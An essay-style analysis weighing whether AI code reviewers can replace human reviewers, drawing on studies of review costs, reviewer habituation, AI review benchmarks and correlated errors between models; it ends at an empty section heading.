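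Dropping human review saves little time if people later spend the same hours on repairs. Skipping review of 100 changes, at 20 minutes each, saves about 33 hours. One extra production incident that occupies five people for an eight-hour day takes 40 hours.

At the company that doubled its output, the share of changes that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code within a week of merging an AI-written change than after merging other changes, He and colleagues found. But the developers were also 4.8 points more likely to open a change that added a feature, which suggests that they were simply busier.

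This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it does not rule out a growing need for repairs. Many defects never lead to a revert, and the follow-up test counts only fixes by the original author. The researchers estimated that, at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, each developer made 2.6 times as many bug fixes as without AI, but only 1.8 times as many changes overall. They could not tell whether these fixes mostly cleared a backlog of old defects or repaired new ones that AI had introduced. If most of the defects were new, some of the extra output went to fixing problems that AI had caused.

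Surveys by DORA, Google's research group on software delivery, give more reason for concern. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that AI increases the amount of software teams deliver but often makes delivery less stable. *Balancing AI tensions* (Baolin and Harvey) adds that developers often spend the time they save writing code on checking it. These findings concern AI use in general, so they don't show how much of the instability comes from weaker review.

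AI review has its own costs, including the fee for running the model. I found no published price per review, but He and colleagues report spending on the coding agent Claude Code, which developers used mainly to write code. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending rose from $42 to $856 per developer, or roughly $19 for each pull request. If an hour of a developer's time costs $100, a 20-minute human review costs about $33, so an AI review would be cheaper even if it cost as much as using AI to write the change.

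The time people spend on the AI's comments may matter more. RovoDev averaged 2.1 comments per pull request, and 38.7% of its comments led to a code change, compared with 44.45% of human comments. At those rates, the team with 80 changes a week would get about 100 AI comments a week that led to no change. At three minutes each, dealing with them would take five hours, half of the ten extra hours the team would need to review all 80 changes itself. In the LeadDev survey, 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what the AI flags. If people also keep reading all the code, AI review must save them time or catch defects they would have missed to be worthwhile.

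## What human reviewers catch, and how often they read

Whether AI reviewers are good enough to replace people depends on how well people review now, which depends on how often they read changes properly and what share of the defects they find when they do. If colleagues read 40% of changes properly and find 60% of the defects in those, human review catches 24% of all defects. An AI reviewer that inspects every change and finds 40% of the defects would catch more overall, even though an attentive person would find more in any single change.

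This calculation assumes that reviewers choose what to read at random. If the online shop's developers skim spelling corrections and read payment code closely, they will catch more than 24% of the defects that matter.

### What people find when they read

Fagan's 82% came from formal inspections in the 1970s. Later studies mostly count what reviewers comment on. Bacchelli and Bird, for example, found that 14% of comments concerned defects. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) cites an older study in which 23% of the problems reviewers found concerned what the code did and 77% concerned how easy it was to maintain. In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015), Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford of Microsoft argued that reviews often find no functional problem that should block a change.

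These percentages are shares of review comments, not detection rates. If a change contains one bug and the reviewer points it out along with six suggestions about names and structure, only 14% of the comments concern a defect, even though the reviewer found every defect. To measure a detection rate, researchers need to know how many defects the code contains, which usually means planting some themselves.

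Indirect evidence also suggests that review helps. Bavota and Russo note in *Four eyes are better than two* (2015) that, in earlier research, parts of a program tended to need fewer fixes after release when people had reviewed more of the changes to them. Teams that review diligently probably test diligently too, so review may not account for the whole difference.

People review code less well when they read too much at once or too fast. *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) describes an older study of 2,500 reviews at the network-equipment maker Cisco, conducted by SmartBear, which sells review software. Reviewers' ability to catch defects dropped sharply when they read more than 200 to 400 lines in one sitting, or faster than about 500 lines an hour. At 500 lines an hour, the median change among DX's customers, which is 72 lines, takes about nine minutes to review.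 The 6,000 lines that an agent wrote in Aviator's trial would take 12 hours, over at least 15 sittings.

Newer experiments show more about what affects reviewers' judgement than about how many bugs they find. In late 2025, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs (*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, 2026). Comments were optional at first, but some engineers left none even on code with bugs, so the researchers required later participants to write at least one. The participants were volunteers who knew that researchers would look at their reviews, and busy reviewers at work may well write even less. The paper doesn't report what share of the bugs the participants found.

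Butler and colleagues tested whether information about the author changes a reviewer's opinion of the code. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference, but engineers rated the same code as worse, less readable and less secure when it seemed to come from a junior engineer instead of a principal engineer. Reviewers apparently use the author's reputation as a shortcut, and an AI agent has no job title for them to consider.

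Reviewers also accept incorrect changes more often when the code is complex. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) found this in a study that asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed revision to a piece of code. Whether the revision was labeled as coming from a person or an AI had no statistically supported effect.

Labelling code as AI-generated can still change how people read it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled code, but their eyes moved across it in much the same way, which the researchers take to mean that they read it no more thoroughly. The researchers chose not to score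 whether anyone found the faults planted in the code.

Khojah and colleagues used code from before the release of ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and Butler and colleagues took most of theirs from earlier studies. So neither experiment could have shown how well people find the mistakes that agents make, even if it had measured detection. This is a serious gap in the evidence for both replacing and keeping human reviewers.

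### What people find after an AI has looked

When AI comments on code and a person approves it, the person often sees the AI's comments before forming their own view. Tufano and colleagues tested how this affects reviews. They planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a review by GPT-4, and some from a list of every planted issue, which the researchers presented as AI output.

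Developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised and mostly looked at the places it had flagged. They reported a greater number of minor problems than developers working alone, but not a greater number of serious ones. They didn't save time, even with the complete list, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, so the experiment doesn't measure how useful today's AI reviewers are. But the tendency to look where the AI pointed comes from people, so better models won't necessarily remove it, and it may grow as people come to trust the AI more. A person who reads the AI's comments first may then be less likely to find what the AI missed, which is the main purpose of a second reviewer. A team could avoid some of this by hiding the AI's comments until the person has finished reading, but people would then report problems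 the AI had already found.

### How often people read agents' changes

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review and only AI systems had reviewed another 23%, so 84% had no recorded human participation.

Maintainers may have read some of the 84% without commenting. The developer who started the agent may also have read the code on her own computer before she opened the pull request, or discussed it with a colleague in a chat. Some of these pull requests were never merged, so even if maintainers ignored them, no bad code from them entered the codebase.

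In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, 69.9% of the agents' pull requests and 69.2% of the people's had no human participation, so the data don't show that maintainers neglect agents' code in particular. The difference between these figures and the overall 84% has more to do with which projects are in the sample than with who wrote the code.

In the same projects, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Most of the other comments count as human review, but that category includes remarks as short as "LGTM" (looks good to me). The presence or absence of comments therefore doesn't prove whether anyone read the code.

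Studies of AI reviewers have a similar problem. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) collects changes that one AI system wrote and another reviewed, but it records only the AI's reviews, so it doesn't show whether a person also reviewed them.

The 84% is probably also out of date. Agarwal and colleagues found that human review of agents' changes had become much more common by early 2026, though they counted only merged changes and used a different set of projects.

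### Whether reviewers become less careful

Developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes. It asked each of them the same questions about changes by AI and by people. Nearly 65% said they initially trust the AI's changes less. If they ran out of time to verify part of a change, 44% would block an AI's change and 19% would block a person's.

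They also want different evidence for an AI's change than for a person's. For a person's change, 41% said tests of the risky behaviour most often convinced them to approve, while 29% relied on thinking through all the critical cases themselves. For an AI's change, only 24% chose tests and 55% chose their own reasoning. This is sensible because the AI may also have written the tests, and an agent that misunderstands the delivery rule can write a test with the same misunderstanding.

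However, thinking through every critical case takes time, and these are answers to a questionnaire. Its questions about people's changes always came first, which may have encouraged respondents to exaggerate the contrast.

Agarwal and colleagues offer an explanation of how reviewers might fall short of such standards. They used articles and Reddit threads to build a causal model of what practitioners think is happening. In this model, agents produce more changes, so reviewers have less time for each and start to skim. Agents' code also tends to look clean and conventional, and one practitioner said that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Often nobody can explain why the agent chose a particular design, so reviewers have to work out the intention before judging whether the code achieves it. After hours of this, they get tired and skim more.

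The model also includes forces that work the other way. Reviewers who distrust AI code read it more closely, and a company can require careful review where mistakes would be expensive. Agarwal and colleagues present the model as a theory for others to test. It shows what practitioners believe, but not how large the effects are.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether reviewers' scrutiny declines over time. They compared the first and second halves of the reviews done by each of 400 people, all of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in popular open-source projects during seven months of 2025. Buenahora quotes the study's figures, without naming it, to argue that many reviewers are cutting corners.

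| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Comments on particular lines also fell, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to have the largest drop in comments.

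Reviewers seem to have become more lenient only toward agents. In the same projects, they approved more of agents' changes over time and fewer of people's. In January they approved 31% of agents' changes and 38% of people's, but by June the approval rate for agents' changes was about ten percentage points higher than for people's. Agents' changes had not become smaller, so size does not explain the rise. Yu and colleagues separated the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date and found that experience explained most of it. They conclude that the most likely cause is habit, and that reviewers who have approved many harmless changes stop checking new ones carefully.

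Their main reason is that comments fell as approvals rose. They argue that a reviewer who had simply learned to trust agents would approve more changes while inspecting them just as closely. But comments don't measure how closely someone inspects a change, because even the most careful reviewer has less to say about better code. The researchers acknowledge that their study has no measure of the code's quality.

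Approvals may also have risen with each person's experience because the code improved, rather than because reviewers became careless. Many people who review an agent's change also started the agent, and with practice they may write clearer instructions or learn which tasks it handles well.

These reviewers approved only 42% of the time even in the last tenth of their reviews, so the study doesn't show people approving everything. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports nearly the same rise in approvals, but it uses the same reviews, so it isn't independent confirmation. Approvals without comment also didn't become more common at the company that doubled its output.

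Agarwal and colleagues point out that their trend is the opposite of the one Yu and colleagues found. Both could be right, because a project can start having people look at nearly every change an agent makes while each person looks less closely, and because the two studies mostly cover different months.

### What a company loses by dropping a formality

Some reviewers clearly approve changes without reading them. Even so, dropping the approval step would lose nothing only if no reviewer ever read the changes, code authors knew this, and nothing could be done about it.

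Review can improve a change before the reviewer opens it. A developer who expects a colleague to read her agent's code may first run it, delete the parts she can't explain and split it into pieces that make sense. These improvements don't appear in the reviewer's comments, so studies that count comments don't measure them. An early Google employee described something close to this effect as the main aim of review.

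This deterrence objection is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Alami and colleagues, who found through interviews and focus groups that peer review turns individual responsibility into shared responsibility, and that an AI reviewer disrupts this because it can't be accountable in return. One practitioner in Agarwal and colleagues' sample says review improves when a team bans "the AI did it" as an excuse. Neither source measures how much worse code changes become when their authors know that no colleague will review them.

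Deterrence probably matters less for agents, which don't risk embarrassment in front of a colleague, but it can still affect the person who submits the agent's work. It is weaker when authors know the reviewer approves everything after ten seconds.

Even without requiring approval before the merge, a company could keep some of the care that developers take when they expect a colleague to read their code. If people read one merged change in twenty, a developer who submits ten changes a week can expect a colleague to read one of them every two weeks on average, and she won't know in advance which one. That may be enough to keep her careful.

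Averages can also hide the few changes where human review matters most. Suppose reviewers glance at 950 of a team's 1,000 changes and read the other 50 properly. If those 50 contain half of the serious mistakes, and readers find 60% of them, human review prevents 30% of all serious mistakes. Abolishing review would let those mistakes through, even though people approve 95% of changes after only a glance. This supports keeping human review for the 50 changes but not for the other 950, and Monperrus would agree. Such selective review only works if the team can identify the 50 in advance.

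If a company finds its reviewers aren't reading, smaller and simpler changes should help, given SmartBear's findings and those of Singh and colleagues. Yu and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, rotating reviewers, having a second person inspect changes from anyone with a long run of approvals, and showing reviewers their own approval rates next to the defects that later turned up. An agent's developer could also supply what reviewers say they want. When Rahman and colleagues asked what would make reviewing an AI's change more efficient, the most common choice was a clear statement of its purpose and constraints, followed by help reproducing the behaviour or a test that demonstrates it.

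Careful reading might take less time than it seems. If each of the 80 weekly changes in the earlier example had 72 lines, reading them all at 500 lines an hour would take about 11.5 hours, well under the 27 hours needed at 20 minutes per change. Real changes vary in size, and a few very large ones could use up the difference. A team of four would probably still have time to read this much, but not ten times as much.

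If a company has tried such measures and its reviewers still approve changes without reading them, it would lose little by dropping the approvals. Dropping them might even help, because nobody would mistake an approval for a check, and the team would have a clearer reason to invest in tests and AI review.

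## What AI reviewers catch

A company that stops requiring human approval because nobody reads the code will depend on AI review to find defects, so it needs to know what share the AI finds. In two benchmarks published in 2026, the best AI reviewers found about a third of the problems they were supposed to find. Human reviewers might do no better, but I found no study that compared them with current AI reviewers on the same changes.

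### How an AI reviewer works

Anthropic's Code Review uses several agents at once to search a change for bugs, and checks each suspected bug before reporting it. Suppose the shop's developer has corrected the delivery rule in one place, and one agent flags the checkout page as possibly still charging for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros. The tool might check this by following such an order through the checkout code. If it finds no delivery charge, it doesn't report the bug.

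The tool then removes duplicates and ranks what remains. Anthropic uses three labels: "important" for a bug the author should fix before merging, "nit" for a minor problem, and "pre-existing" for a bug that was in the codebase before the change. The checkout bug would probably count as pre-existing, because the developer's change didn't cause it. By default the tool looks for bugs that would break live software and ignores formatting and missing tests, but a company can add its own rules.

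The labels don't stop anyone from merging. The tool gives GitHub the same neutral result whether it finds an important bug, crashes, or runs out of time. A company that wants to block changes with important bugs has to write its own rule, and that rule should not treat a failed review as a clean one.

Before Anthropic used the tool on its own code, 16% of pull requests received substantive review comments, compared with 54% afterwards. Anthropic also reports that the tool finds issues in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. Engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

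These figures suggest that many changes used to merge with little scrutiny and now get some. They don't give a detection rate, because Anthropic doesn't report how many bugs the tool missed. The 1% may also be too low, since an engineer can ignore a wrong finding without marking it.

A review costs $15 to $25 on average, depending on the size and complexity of the change. For the team with 80 changes a week, that comes to about $1,600 a week, compared with $2,700 for 27 hours of human review at $100 an hour. But a company can set the tool to run every time the author adds code. If it ran twice per change on average, it would cost about $3,200 a week, more than the human reviewers.

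### Defects that people had missed

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of AI review on bugs that the company's reviewers had failed to stop. By the company's estimate, an AI that reviewed every change would have stopped, before release, about one in three of the bugs that went on to cause incidents on its chatbot's website, claude.ai.

Preventing a third of these bugs would be a substantial improvement, because they had got past all of Anthropic's checks at the time, presumably including human review in most cases. But the test leaves out every bug that people caught before release, so it can't show what would happen if AI replaced human reviewers. Anthropic also doesn't report how many false alarms the AI raised.

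Results like this depend on the model and on how much code it is given. In March 2026 Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, to clear the model's earlier reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour. A bug made the program keep clearing it at every later step, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed tests and several human and automated reviews, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, according to its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

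Anthropic then ran its AI reviewer on the faulty change again. With access to the other codebases involved, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not. This is a single bug, and by then the engineers knew which codebases mattered. In an ordinary review, someone would have to include them without knowing there was a bug.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on a larger set of defects that people had missed in open-source software. The researchers started from SWE-bench, the collection of bug reports and fixes that Monperrus cites. For each bug, they found the earlier pull request that had last changed the faulty lines and asked AI reviewers to review it without telling them about the bug.

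One of the changes affected how Django, a toolkit for building websites, turns web addresses into links. The code stripped punctuation from the end of an address, but it calculated the cutoff point using a different version of the text, so stray letters could end up outside the link. An AI reviewer got credit if one of its comments identified this mistake.

Pereira and colleagues dropped bugs that they couldn't trace to exactly one pull request and those that a language model judged careful review could not have prevented. This left 174 of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, all from projects written in Python. Their main measure is the known-defect detection rate (KDDR):

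KDDR = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*_B) / *B*

Here *B* is the number of cases, and *d* is 1 if at least one comment on a case identifies the known defect and 0 otherwise. A second measure, the usefulness rate, is (*H* + *S*) / *R*, where *H* is the number of comments that identify the known defect, *S* is the number of other valid suggestions, and *R* is the total number of comments.

Four language models reviewed the changes in two ways. In one, they wrote a review in a single pass. In the other, they also criticised that review, looked for bugs they had missed and revised it. The benchmark also included Gemini Code Assist, a commercial AI reviewer from Google. Three other language models scored the comments, and the table shows the average of their scores.

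| AI reviewer | Known defects found | Useful comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, revised review | 33.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2, revised review | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 28.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 23.4% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, revised review | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, single pass | 14.0% | 64.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, revised review | 13.4% | 61.2% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 78.0% |
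| GPT-OSS 20B, single pass | 7.1% | 53.3% |

The best reviewers found just under 60 of the 174 defects, or about a third. With so few cases, GPT-5.2's true detection rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 42%.

A company can't judge an AI reviewer by whether its comments make sense. About 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, so a team that tried it for a month might well be pleased, but it missed more than nine in ten of the known defects. The 78% is uncertain, because one judge accepted 58% of the comments and another accepted 98%. The judges agreed much more closely on how many defects the tool found.

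The two stronger models found a larger share of high-severity defects than of medium-severity ones. With revision, GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of high-severity defects and 27.0% of medium ones, and GPT-5-mini found 48.8% and 26.0%. The two weaker models showed no clear difference. A bug that breaks a central feature may be easier to spot than one that affects an unusual case. An AI reviewer with these rates would still prevent more harm than its overall score of one-third suggests.

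AI reviewers probably do better than this now. GPT-5.2 is about a year old, and the strongest models of December 2026 are far more capable. The models in the benchmark also couldn't run the code or use tools, while Anthropic's reviewer examines the whole codebase and checks possible problems before reporting them.

Some of the 174 defects may also have been impossible to find. A language model filtered them by checking whether the later fix repaired a mistake from an earlier change. But a reviewer may have been unable to see that mistake at the time, and the last change to a faulty line may not have introduced the fault. On the other hand, the bugs and their fixes are public, so the models may have been trained on some of them, which would make their scores too high.

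People had merged every one of these defects. The original pull requests received an average of 36 comments, so many of them got far more discussion than a typical change. The best AI reviewers found about a third of the defects. The original reviewers would score close to zero on the same cases, but that would be an unfair measure of human review because the benchmark leaves out everything they caught.

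### Problems that people had found

A company that replaces its human reviewers also needs to know whether AI would find what they find now. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with c-CRAB, a benchmark built from human comments on real pull requests.

Two reviewers can describe the same bug in different words, so comparing the text of their comments doesn't work well. Zhang and colleagues instead had a language model turn each human comment into a test that fails on the original code and passes once the problem is fixed. In the benchmark, an AI reviewer comments on a code change, a coding agent revises the code to follow those comments, and the test shows whether the revision fixed the problem.

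In one case, a human reviewer had noticed that a function for checking a keyboard's layout would crash on certain malformed inputs. OpenAI's coding agent Codex described the same problem in different words, and the revised code passed the test.

The researchers started with 1,313 human comments and kept 234, from 184 pull requests. They removed comments that only asked a question or gave an opinion, comments they couldn't turn into a working test, and comments about problems the coding agent couldn't fix even when given the comment.

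| AI reviewer | Comments per change | Passed, tests that run the code | Passed, tests that inspect its text | Passed, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

The four tools together passed 41.5% of the tests, counting every test that at least one of them passed. The paper lists human reviewers at 100%, but that score was guaranteed because every test comes from a problem that a person had raised, and the researchers discarded those where the human comment didn't lead to a fix.

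The scores also somewhat understate how well the AI reviewers did. Only 42 of the 234 tests run the code and check what it does, while the other 192 inspect its text and can reject a reasonable alternative. In one pull request, a developer had limited a piece of stored text to 200 characters. The human reviewer wanted a type of field without that limit. Claude Code flagged the same limit but suggested a similar field that allowed 400 characters. This was a worse solution than the human's, and the revised code failed the test even though Claude Code had caught the problem.

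Claude Code, PR-Agent and Codex each passed 16 of the 42 tests that run the code. Codex made about a quarter as many comments as Claude Code, so developers would have much less to read.

The tools did best on functional errors and on inputs the code failed to handle. They did worst on documentation and design, and passed only 8% to 27% of the tests about how easy the code is to maintain. Many review comments on these topics depend on knowing the project. One reviewer had asked for a particular way of detecting the program's runtime environment because the rest of the codebase did it that way. An AI reviewer might learn such conventions if it searched the codebase or if developers wrote them down. Missing them usually doesn't harm users immediately, but it could make the codebase harder to change over time.

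### What developers do with AI suggestions

Benchmarks measure whether an AI reviewer finds a problem, but the finding helps only if somebody acts on it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects from 2022 to November 2025. When review comments included replacement code, developers adopted 56.5% of the suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers.

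However, the AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673. At those rates, developers adopted about 14,600 suggestions from AI and 14,500 from people, and did not adopt more than 73,000 of the AI suggestions. Whether the adopted AI suggestions are worth the extra reviewing depends on how long developers take to dismiss a bad one.

AI's lead is much larger for suggestions about defects, where developers adopted about 5,500 from AI and 330 from people. But this comparison understates what people found, because a person who spots a bug often describes it or asks a question instead of writing replacement code. Only 21% of the conversations that people started contained replacement code, compared with 57% of those that AI started.

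A low adoption rate also doesn't mean that the AI was usually wrong. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had responded to but not adopted. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect and 16.4% were unnecessary. In another 24.0% of cases, the developer fixed the code differently, so the AI had probably identified a real problem. We know less about the suggestions that got no answer, and around 86% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended with the AI's first comment.

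More than 95% of the AI comments proposed improvements or reported defects. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand the change, such as questions about why the author had removed something. These questions can reveal that a change shouldn't exist, and Poll thinks review is mainly for finding such changes.

Adoption rates vary with the tool and the setting. At Atlassian, RovoDev's comments led to code changes almost as often as human reviewers' comments did. An open-source maintainer who never asked for an AI review may be more likely to ignore one than an employee whose company has chosen and adjusted the tool.

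*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) judges AI reviewers by the merge rates of pull requests from projects with AI-generated code. Of 281 pull requests with comments only from automated reviewers, 45.2% were merged, compared with 68.4% of 1,176 with comments only from people. The paper concludes that AI cannot effectively replace human reviewers.

A lower merge rate for changes reviewed only by AI doesn't show that AI reviews are worse, because a high merge rate is not the aim of review. A reviewer who approved everything would have a merge rate of 100%. Maintainers may also comment on the changes they are already interested in and leave the rest to the bots. The changes without human comments would then have merged less often even if the AI reviews had been perfect.

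Chowdhury and colleagues also looked for noise in the 98 pull requests that had only automated comments and were closed without merging. They counted a comment as useful if it dealt with matters such as crashes, security or performance, which they identified partly by searching for keywords. In 60% of these pull requests, no more than 30% of the comments were useful by this measure.

They infer that noisy comments contributed to the failures, but they didn't run the same analysis on the 127 pull requests that merged, which may have been just as noisy. The most common reviewer among the 98 was GitHub Advanced Security, which is mainly a conventional code scanner. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well language models review code.

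### What AI finds in an audit

Security researchers who audit a whole program can give an AI much more time than it gets to review one change. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that OpenAI called the discovery "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory". Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, calls it one of the most consequential security discoveries AI has made so far.

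People had searched PHP's code for security flaws before. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) describes a two-month audit in 2024, in which specialists from the security company Quarkslab read code by hand and tested the running software. The budget covered only the most critical components, so the auditors may have missed the flaws that AI found simply because they never examined the code that contained them.

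People had also done part of the work. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that, with AI assistance, researchers turned a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers into working attacks within two weeks. Developers may therefore have known that something was wrong without realising how dangerous it was. If the bug was only two years old, it may not have existed when the auditors examined the code.

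Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software during the first weeks of a project called Glasswing. Neither this case nor the PHP one gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the AI overlooked, and audits that find nothing rarely make the news. But both show that AI can find severe defects that skilled people had missed in widely used software, so the benchmark scores of one-third are not a limit on what AI can do.

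It is less clear how much of this ability carries over to ordinary code review. An auditor can choose where to look, try an attack and spend weeks on one suspicion, while Anthropic's reviewer takes 20 minutes on average. A company could narrow the gap by paying for much longer AI reviews of its login and payment code.

### The missing human comparison

Pereira and colleagues conclude from the one-third detection rate that AI reviewers should assist people but not decide what merges. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe them as complements to people, not replacements. This may be good advice, but neither benchmark shows that people would catch more. One includes only defects that people let through, and the other only problems that people raised, so the design of each benchmark fixed the human score in advance.

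The two results allow a rough guess at how AI and human reviewers compare. If an AI reviewer finds a third of the defects that people miss and a third of those that people find, it finds a third of all defects, however good the people are. People would do better on their own only if they caught more than a third. The reviewers in the earlier example read 40% of changes properly and found 60% of the defects in those, so they caught 24% of all defects, fewer than the AI would. They would catch 48%, more than the AI, if they read 80% of changes properly.

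This calculation equates two benchmarks that measure different things. They used different AI reviewers, and many of the comments in c-CRAB concern maintainability rather than defects. The human numbers are also invented, because the studies of human review don't include a usable detection rate.

A fair test would give the same code changes to current AI reviewers and to developers who know the codebase. Some changes would contain known defects, chosen without regard to who had found or missed them, and others would contain none, to measure false alarms. Neither group would see the other's comments, and the researchers would record how long each developer took and how much each AI review cost. Some developers should review during a normal working day without knowing which changes belong to the test, because volunteers in an experiment may read more carefully than developers with other changes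 waiting.

Until someone runs such a test, a company can run a smaller one on its own past changes. It can run an AI reviewer on changes that later caused incidents, as Anthropic did, and on changes where a colleague caught a serious bug before the merge. If the AI finds most of the bugs that colleagues caught, replacing human reviewers would sacrifice little protection. If it finds only a third, replacing them would let many such bugs through, even if the AI also caught some that people had missed.

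## Whether one AI is an independent check on another

If one AI reviewer finds only a third of the defects, a company can run several, as Monperrus proposes. But extra reviewers do not help with a bug that all of them overlook.

### The chance that both miss a defect

Two checks are independent when one missing a defect does not make the other likelier to miss it. If one reviewer misses a share *a* of all defects and another misses a share *b*, the probability that both miss a given defect is

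*ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

Here *r* is the correlation between the reviewers' misses, which is 0 if the reviewers are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same defects.

Suppose each reviewer misses 67% of defects. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.67 × 0.67, or 45%, of defects, so together they find 55%. If the correlation *r* between their misses is 0.6, the share that both miss rises by 13 percentage points to 58%. Together they then find 42%, only 9 points more than the 33% that one reviewer finds alone.

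Reviewers with nothing in common can still tend to miss the same defects, because some defects are harder to find than others. If two reviewers each miss 40% of the easier half and 94% of the harder half, each misses 67% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each half, 52% of all defects will be missed by both, compared with 45% if their misses were independent across all defects.

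Correlated errors also matter when one agent writes the code and another reviews it. A model that writes a wrong line because it misunderstands something will probably accept the same line when it reviews the code.

### Four reviewers on the same changes

The c-CRAB benchmark, which tests whether AI reviewers raise the problems that people had raised, shows how much real tools overlap. Claude Code passed 32.1% of the tests, Devin 24.8%, PR-Agent 23.1% and Codex 20.1%. If their misses were independent, the share that at least one of them passed would be

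1 − (0.679 × 0.752 × 0.769 × 0.799) = 68.6%

Zhang and colleagues report that 41.5% of the 234 tests were passed by at least one of the four AI tools. Claude Code passed 75 tests, and the other three tools together added 22. If the tools had the same scores but were independent, those three would have added about 86. On average, 2.4 of the four tools passed each test that any of them passed.

Some of this overlap comes from the benchmark, since all four tools may fail a test that rejects reasonable fixes. But a company that buys four AI reviewers should expect much less from them together than their separate scores suggest.

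### Why reviewers miss the same defects

Two AI reviewers can make the same mistake because they use the same model, misread the same specification, or lack the same information. Using a different model for one of them helps only with mistakes that come from the model itself.

Models repeat their own mistakes. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the software blogger paddo (2026) had models redo real changes from a company's codebase and ran tests on the results. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another change, every model failed.

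*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a larger scale. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems, and the researchers put the programs in groups of five and took each group's majority answer. Groups from a single model achieved 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups from a mix of models achieved 44%. Varying the prompt made little difference, so telling one copy of a model to think step by step and another to be creative is a poor substitute for using a second model.

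A shared specification can mislead different models in the same way. The clearest demonstration is *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), in which agents wrote a missile-launch program from the same specification that human programmers had used in a well-known 1986 experiment. The researchers ran 48 of the agents' programs, in three programming languages, on a million random inputs. On 429 of these inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

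The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Using different agent products helped only a little. Among pairs of faulty programs from different products, 87 of 158 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same product.

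These agents were writing programs, not reviewing them, but a reviewer that misreads a specification the same way the author did will approve the wrong code. For example, both might assume that the online shop's 50-euro minimum applies before vouchers are deducted, when the shop means after.

Missing information, such as an unwritten plan to end free delivery, is a different problem, because no model can learn it from the code. Companies can give an AI reviewer more to read. For example, GitHub (2026) lets customers connect its AI reviewer to issue trackers, documentation and records of past incidents. This helps only if somebody has written the information down, and an outdated document could mislead every agent that reads it.

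### How often AI products review their own code

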